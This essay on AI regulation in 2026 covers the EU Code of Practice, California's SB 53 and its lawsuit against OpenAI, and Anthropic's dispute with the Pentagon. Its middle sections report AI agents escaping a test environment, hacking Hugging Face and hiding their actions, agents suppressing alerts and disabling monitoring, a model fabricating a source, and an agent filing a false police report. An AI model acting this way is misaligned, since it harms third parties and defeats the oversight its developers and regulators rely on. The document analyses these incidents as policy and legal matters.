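The EU can fine the same companies if they break its rules, so it does not have to rely on a promise alone (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026).

The AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from attack. The act describes these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and others, explains in more detail how to fulfil them. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the last applies only to the most advanced models.

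A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that companies can sign at any time and that non-signatories must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signatories could still be fined, since the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations.

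Signing the code can lower the cost of complying (c in the compliance condition). Suppose a company would spend $6 million developing its own way to prove compliance, but only $4 million using the code's forms and procedures. It would save $2 million by signing, even if it distrusted the Commission. But if the code also contained $3 million of measures that the act didn't require, signing would cost $7 million, and the company would be better off refusing however much it trusted the Commission.

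Most of the big American developers signed the EU Commission's AI Code. Euronews reported 26 early signatories in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. TechInformed reported in 2025 that no Chinese companies had signed, and leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were still missing from the September 2026 list.

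### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. According to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), he said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. The last complaint is about cost and the limits of the Commission's authority. A company could accept the law and still reject Commission guidance that adds duties the legislature did not pass.

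Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta was still refusing the first code shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Yet by the end of July, according to the European Commission, Meta had joined about 190 organisations in committing to a different voluntary EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. That code is also a way to meet duties in the AI Act. Accepting only the second code fits better with an objection to what the first one required than with a rejection on principle of guidance from Brussels, although labelling may also have been cheaper or more useful to a company that runs social networks.

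xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it accused the rest of the code of "overreach". It must therefore find another way to show that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright. As in California, xAI accepted rules on safety and resisted rules on data, so its objection seems to depend more on the subject than on which government is asking.

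### What companies have done since

The clearest evidence that the code changed a developer's commitments concerns manipulation, the risk that people will use a model to deceive or influence others on a large scale. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, removing persuasion from the severe risks to test for before release and addressing it through its terms of service instead. An outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon.

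CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess under the code's safety chapter: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws. The framework covers assessing and reducing all four risks (OpenAI, 2026).

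California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the EU code is the most likely reason OpenAI included it. OpenAI had decided only a year earlier that the subject belonged elsewhere, so it probably followed the guidance without coming to believe that the Commission was right.

But the change may be mostly formal. OpenAI says it designed the new framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses it as its public summary under the code. It still bases its approach to the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework. To tell whether OpenAI's conduct has also changed, outsiders would need to see its tests for manipulation and know whether a bad result has ever delayed a model.

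Customers can also reward a developer for signing the EU's codes, even if neither they nor the developer has much confidence in the Commission. A European bank that builds a product on OpenAI's model, for example, has its own legal duties and may prefer a supplier with recognised paperwork. OpenAI's customer help page, *EU AI Act*, cites the company's support for the codes and links to the new framework.

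The record of companies outside the code is more mixed. Meta did not sign the code but still published a new safety framework in April 2026. In August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission lists 22 signatories, counting xAI, so at least nine of these companies were outside the code. Many may be small developers that never studied the rules, so their silence is weak evidence of distrust.

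### Guidance written with the industry

Governments often involve companies in writing guidance because developers know which tests are possible and what they cost. Companies may also accept the result more readily if officials have listened to them, as Tyler's work on procedural justice would predict. OpenAI's response fits this account. In a July 2025 update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), the company said it had taken part in developing the code, and called the result "workable" and based on the industry's best practices.

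Companies may accept guidance because it asks for what they already do. OpenAI said in the same update that signing "reinforces" many safety measures it had pioneered. A year later, *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) again described the code as building on OpenAI's existing work. OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that taking part in the drafting made it trust the Commission, since it might have signed any code so similar to its own policies.

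A study of an earlier draft of the code supports part of the objection. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* collected passages relevant to the draft's 16 safety and security commitments from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. It found many such passages, which suggests that the code covered subjects the industry had already written about. But the study did not assess whether the companies complied. A sentence saying that a company "considers" outside testing would be relevant to a measure that requires it, but would not come close to meeting it.

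A code based on the best existing practice can still be useful. Companies that are behind the leaders have to do more to meet it, and the leaders find it harder to drop a practice when competition gets tougher. For example, OpenAI had moved manipulation out of its main framework, and the code brought the subject back. Some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft of the code also downgraded manipulation, so the final version could easily have matched OpenAI's new policy.

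Guidance can also become more demanding after companies have signed it. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that, at the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the office said information about how people use a model after release can inform its risk assessment. The office also said that companies may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof. These clauses let a developer argue that its model adds little to existing dangers, which is tempting when a rival has just released a similar model.

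A company that expects the office to interpret the code unreasonably has a good reason not to sign, and Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty has some basis. In October 2026, more than a year after the code came out, the European Commission was still publishing advice on how to read one of the code's commitments. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) discusses how a company should divide responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking its risks, and includes a detailed checklist. But a company that refuses to sign also faces uncertainty, because it still has to satisfy the same office under the act's more general wording and has no seat on the taskforce where signatories can argue about what the code means.

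## What happens when a regulator enforces against an AI developer?

Legal authority works partly because people expect officials to use it. For most of 2026, AI developers had little basis for that expectation, since SB 53 was new and the EU could not fine them until August. The first public dispute under SB 53 began in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. California took no public action on the accusation. In November, the state sued OpenAI under much older laws over a more serious failure.

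### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three sets of hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule it out and applied the "High" label as a precaution.

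The Midas Project argued that the label triggered a further duty under OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. The group claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

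The Midas Project read the framework as requiring the safeguards whenever a model had High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. In a note in the system card, the company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest the stricter reading, and it promised to be more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

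Even OpenAI's reading leaves a problem, because the company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The blogger thezvi argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI should have followed the rule it used for hacking and treated the model as highly autonomous until the company could show otherwise. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

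OpenAI was a little less inconsistent than this suggests. The hacking tests suggested that the model had reached the High level, but the company says the substitute tests of autonomy suggested otherwise. A court would have to decide whether those substitutes were good enough. OpenAI could not easily argue that it had the safeguards anyway. It had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring was not in real time and would not adequately protect against the risks of internal use.

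A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it apparently has not announced any finding since.

The dispute shows how a company's own text can become the legal standard. OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and from January 2026 the state could fine the company for not following it. A judge would have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI's staff may never have expected a court to read. Courts often interpret unclear contracts against the party that wrote them, but unclear penal laws in favour of the accused. A safety framework under SB 53 is a bit like both, and no court has yet decided which approach applies.

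If courts accept a developer's later account of what it meant, the developer can explain away almost any breach. If they adopt the strictest plausible reading instead, developers will have a good reason to promise less. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by clarifying the wording before the release, as SB 53 allows and the Midas Project pointed out.

The possible fine was unlikely to affect OpenAI's decision. thezvi said that a company would not delay such a model by even a day to avoid a fine of a few million dollars.

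### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting threshold

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test involved two models, one of which OpenAI had not released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. California says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later.

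Four days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment in models that its own staff use on a large scale. The same protections were in dispute in February. The July test used different models, so the incident doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it does make the subject of the February dispute look less like a technicality.

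SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and a hack by escaped AI agents sounds like an obvious example. Yet the state said that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury;
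- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack, and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. There is some reason to apply it, because the Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the agent tried to hide its actions, and OpenAI was testing its hacking skills, not its honesty. But officials would also have had to conclude that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard to measure after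 an attack that did not cause one.

The threshold therefore leaves out most near misses. A regulator would probably learn more, and sooner, from ten escapes that hurt nobody than from one that killed 50 people. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, two years earlier.

A developer can violate other parts of SB 53 even when an incident falls below the reporting threshold. OpenAI had to follow its framework in July whether or not anybody got hurt. In a case on those grounds, however, the attorney general would probably have faced the question of what the framework required again.

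### Fifteen attorneys general and a subpoena

Attorneys general from 15 states other than California acted first. On 3 August, they wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They asked the company to preserve 11 categories of documents, including its internal reviews of the incident and staff complaints about safeguards. They demanded that it protect whistleblowers and asked it to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely.

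A letter can't compel a company to stop testing. But the request to keep documents had some force, because the attorneys general warned that OpenAI could face court sanctions if it destroyed evidence and a lawsuit followed. On 21 August one of the signatories, Alabama's attorney general, issued a subpoena (a legal demand for documents). The state said it wanted to find out whether OpenAI had broken Alabama's law against deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

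California served its own subpoena at the end of September, after opening a formal investigation of the incident. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

Fifteen Republicans wrote the August letter, while California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat. A developer that distrusts officials can often dismiss an investigation as partisan, but that is harder when Republicans and Democrats are asking for the same documents.

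### Why California sued under older laws

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

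The suit has two legal bases. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that fills a town with smoke. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, sets out how the state applies them:

- **Fraud.** OpenAI made misleading public statements about the safety of its models, and its agents used stolen or false credentials to enter other companies' systems.
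- **Unfairness.** OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.
- **Nuisance.** The break-ins interfered with other people's use of their property, and OpenAI's testing endangers anyone in California with a device connected to the internet.

These laws have several advantages over SB 53 in a case like this one. They have no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and they let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas the penalty in SB 53 is a fine. The state also doesn't need to win the argument over the Preparedness Framework, although it does allege that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If OpenAI publicly promised strict controls that it did not have, the promise may have been deceptive whatever the framework required.

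These laws are also weak because they are broad. A judge can tell fairly easily whether a company has published a framework, but "unfair" has no precise meaning in AI testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the court must decide the nuisance claim by weighing the potential harm against the social value of the testing. OpenAI could argue that it tests models for hacking ability in order to prevent attacks, and that a model is more dangerous if it has never been given a difficult test. The state would presumably answer that it objects to leaky test environments, not to testing.

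Other states had already used similar laws against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued over harm from ChatGPT under the state's deceptive-practices law and called ChatGPT a public nuisance. At least eight more states have sued over ChatGPT. According to Vinyas, most of these suits cite the escaped agents mainly because OpenAI hid the incidents, and what they implied about safety, from ChatGPT's users. California instead treats the owners of the attacked systems and the general public as the victims.

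### What the suit asks for

California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the unfair practices and abate the nuisance by fixing its cause. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the company would have to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. The request is still rather vague. Vinyas notes that some other states have asked for more specific orders, such as a halt to the development of new models until a third party has verified the safeguards.

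The state also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition and give up the resulting profits. Finally, it asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The size of that bill depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 losses were one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company, the penalties would be:

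80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half of the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. But if the court decided that misleading safety statements had deceived a million users and counted each user separately, the penalty under the same formula would be $5 billion. A developer can't predict its penalty within a factor of 10,000, which may frighten a cautious company more than a fixed fine of $1 million would.

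OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

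OpenAI's objection that it was treated unequally matters because consistency is part of procedural justice. Other developers have had incidents too. Four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Press reports attribute the incident to an Anthropic model. But a regulator with limited staff has to choose a first case, and a multi-day attack on another company is a sensible choice. If the state ignores similar incidents at OpenAI's competitors over the next year, OpenAI's objection will look much stronger.

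No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, and no further filings appear to have become public by early December. Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's summary, thought the suit would probably move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is under way. Models can change a great deal during a case that lasts two or three years.

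### Does enforcement teach developers to say less?

Bonta's office built part of its case on OpenAI's own statements. Associated Press reports that the state cites two findings the company published. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state also notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps to show that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. Bonta called it "only one of 80 known incidents", a figure he got from OpenAI.

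The 15 attorneys general had used OpenAI's words in a similar way. In its July announcement, the company said it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking. Two weeks later, the attorneys general cited this admission in their letter as evidence of recklessness. They also used OpenAI's description of the test to define the tests it should stop.

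A developer could learn from this to publish less. thezvi made a version of this argument in February, before any of these suits, saying that SB 53 was punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A competitor with a vaguer framework and a less detailed system card would have given the Midas Project less evidence to use. In the compliance condition, every quotation in a lawsuit raises k, the expected harm from handing over information, even for a company that thinks Bonta is fair and competent.

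The opposing view is that silence carries greater legal risk. Much of California's suit concerns deception, and hiding an incident while reassuring the public would make a deception charge worse. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Vinyas thought that stonewalling, if proved, would be "pretty damning" for a company that praises transparency in public.

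A small calculation shows when each view should be right. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, while concealing it would cost $100 million if the truth came out. A company that cares only about money will disclose if

q × $100 million > $20 million

where q is the chance that the truth comes out anyway. The company should therefore disclose if q is above 20%.

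An attack on another company is likely to become known even if the developer doesn't disclose it. Hugging Face found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI had no realistic chance of keeping it secret. A worrying result in an internal test may have almost no chance of becoming known unless the developer discloses it or an employee speaks up. Lawsuits should therefore make developers only slightly less candid about incidents with outside victims, but more reluctant to disclose internal findings.

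The calculation leaves out others who can demand the truth, such as investors. Anthropic recently filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares to the public, and US securities law requires it to warn investors of material risks. The four nonprofits quote Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If Anthropic had tried to deprive these plaintiffs of a quotation by leaving out a risk it considered material, investors could have sued it for the omission.

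### What OpenAI did under investigation

So far OpenAI has published more about its failures since officials began to investigate. On 16 September, six weeks after the letter from the attorneys general, it introduced a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, and released six reports. Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, any employee can flag a possible incident, and the company's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to make it public.

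Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if an incident is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex, so the framework sets no fixed deadline for the kind of incident that caused the most alarm.

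The six reports contain facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from October 2025 in which a model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it as a source. OpenAI waited 11 months to tell the public. Its new head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed". OpenAI released that statement while several states were investigating it, which suggests that its lawyers had not persuaded everyone to keep quiet.

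The findings on disabled monitoring and on supervision are even better evidence, because OpenAI published them after California served its subpoena. OpenAI may have prepared the October disclosure before then, but it had more than a month to reconsider the November research and still published it.

These facts weigh against the fear that enforcement silences developers, but they come from one company over a few months. OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists, customers and its own staff, so it might have published the same reports without any investigation by attorneys general. It also wanted to influence future rules. It said it hoped other developers would adopt similar standards, and in August it had asked California to strengthen SB 53. The suit is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

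If Bonta's account is right, OpenAI has been less forthcoming with the state than with the public. It publishes what it chooses but resists handing over what officials ask for. The six reports cover only a small part of the more than 80 losses of control that it acknowledged to the state, though the two numbers may not count the same kind of event. Distrust could explain why it is less open with the state, but so could ordinary legal caution, since any company that expects to be a defendant in several states will limit what it gives those states' lawyers.

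Other developers have disclosed incidents since July. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all described similar behaviour, months after it happened. The attack on Hugging Face probably prompted some of them to search their records. If the suit makes developers more cautious, they may first start publishing later and in less detail, because withdrawing a reporting system altogether would attract attention.

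### What the EU can do

The European Commission has stronger powers over the same companies. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can demand documents and information about a general-purpose model, and can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, so OpenAI could have committed an offence if it had answered the Commission as Bonta alleges it answered California. The company would have the right to state its case before being fined, and could ask the EU's highest court to review the fine.

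| | California's SB 53 | California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report a hack like the one in July? | No, in the state's view | No reporting duty | Unclear |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus profits | 3% of worldwide revenue |
| Who decides on the penalty? | A court | A court | The Commission, subject to court review |
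| Can officials change how a company tests? | Only by holding it to its own framework | Yes, through a court order | Yes, by requiring measures against a serious risk |

As far as outsiders can tell, the AI Office has used only the mildest of these powers, in its August requests for information. By early December it had been able to enforce for four months, too short a time to judge how it would treat a dangerous incident.

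The EU AI Act's duty to report incidents also has gaps. Developers of the most advanced models must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The act defines these by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack might count as serious harm to property, but a developer could reasonably argue otherwise. An agent that escapes but is caught before doing damage would almost certainly fall outside the definition, as it does in California.

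The second gap is that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. One of the two models in the July test was unreleased, and many dangerous failures will probably happen before release, when developers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. The Commission could argue that the exemption does not cover an attack on a real company, because its effects reach outside the laboratory, but nobody has tested that argument in court.

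The Code of Practice narrows these gaps for the companies that signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI. They have five days to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from the day they learn that their model was involved. Those five days would have started late in July, because OpenAI did not notice the attack until its victim complained.

The reports are confidential, so the public can't see whether OpenAI sent one about Hugging Face. Confidentiality reduces the risk that a rival or a plaintiff will use a candid report. But the office that reads the report can also start the process of fining the company, which is the risk that matters most to a developer that distrusts Brussels.

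## What happens when government acts without published rules?

A developer can read California's or the EU's law in advance, plan around it and argue about it in court. In 2026 the American federal government gave orders to AI developers, mostly without publishing the rules it was applying. It blacklisted Anthropic after a contract dispute, used a still-unpublished letter to make the company withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. Anthropic publicly objected to both actions against it, so its response shows how far authority works on a company that disputes how officials use it.

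### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

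Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but refused to let a supplier hold a veto over the military. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept this. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

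Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. A formal designation followed on 3 March. Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law behind the designation | Ruling |
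|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Section 3252 | For Anthropic, provisionally |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Section 4713 | Refused to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Section 3252 | For Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Section 4713 | For the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

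In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had not given the company a fair process first. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Officials conceded that Anthropic could not access a model once the military was using it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Their remaining justification was that they did not trust Anthropic, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company after blacklisting it, which it is unlikely to have done if it suspected the company of sabotage.

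The appeals court in Washington was interpreting a broader law, Section 4713. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Section 3252 requires a risk from "an adversary", while Section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. The majority held that, regardless of its motives, Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military needed.

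The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, makes the same argument in more practical terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It says that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. An army needs to know before a battle whether its software will work. But Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly. Anthropic warns in its petition for a rehearing that the majority's reading presumptively applies to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

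The two rulings are compatible because they apply different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but the Washington ruling does not bar other agencies from buying Claude. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but objected to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from everyone else.

The courts differed more sharply on procedure. Lin held that the Pentagon had harmed Anthropic by failing to follow the required steps. The majority in Washington called similar failures harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed the decision. That reasoning would do little to reassure a company concerned with procedural justice, because it would want a hearing that could change officials' minds.

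On 18 November, the government urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

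### What "voluntary" means in Executive Order 14409

While the lawsuits were under way, the White House was deciding how to handle models that are very good at hacking. In late May, it had already invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order when an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks stopped the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

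The text in the Federal Register sets out a process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which it has chosen together with the government.

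The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. Suppose a developer wants banks and power companies to have its model on 1 September, so that they can fix weaknesses in their systems before everyone gets it on 1 October. The government could have it from 2 August, two months before the public. The order does not limit how long partners may have the model before the public release.

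The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, run the process and consult several White House advisers and the Commerce Department. The order promises developers "appropriate" protection for their secrets. It also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose model leaked would need to find another law to sue under.

The order is voluntary in that it imposes no duty or penalty. It expressly does not authorise any requirement for a licence or pre-release clearance. But it preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. A developer can legally decline to take part, and officials annoyed or alarmed by its refusal can still use export controls, procurement law or the Defense Production Act.

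Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives the government a role in choosing partners but no criteria for the choice. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this role could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports.

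The leading developers were more welcoming. Three months after the Pentagon blacklisted it, Anthropic called the order "an important step", according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI wanted a binding law requiring CAISI, the federal testing centre, to test the most powerful models before release.

### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory power instead. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is still the main public account of the letter's contents.

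The letter was an export-control directive that cited national security authorities. American export rules can treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export, just like shipping it abroad. They also let the Commerce Department impose a requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a regulation, so the department can act unusually quickly.

The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that day, including Americans. It said this was the only way to be sure of complying. Few online services know their users' nationalities, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and customers to consider whether they now need controls to check.

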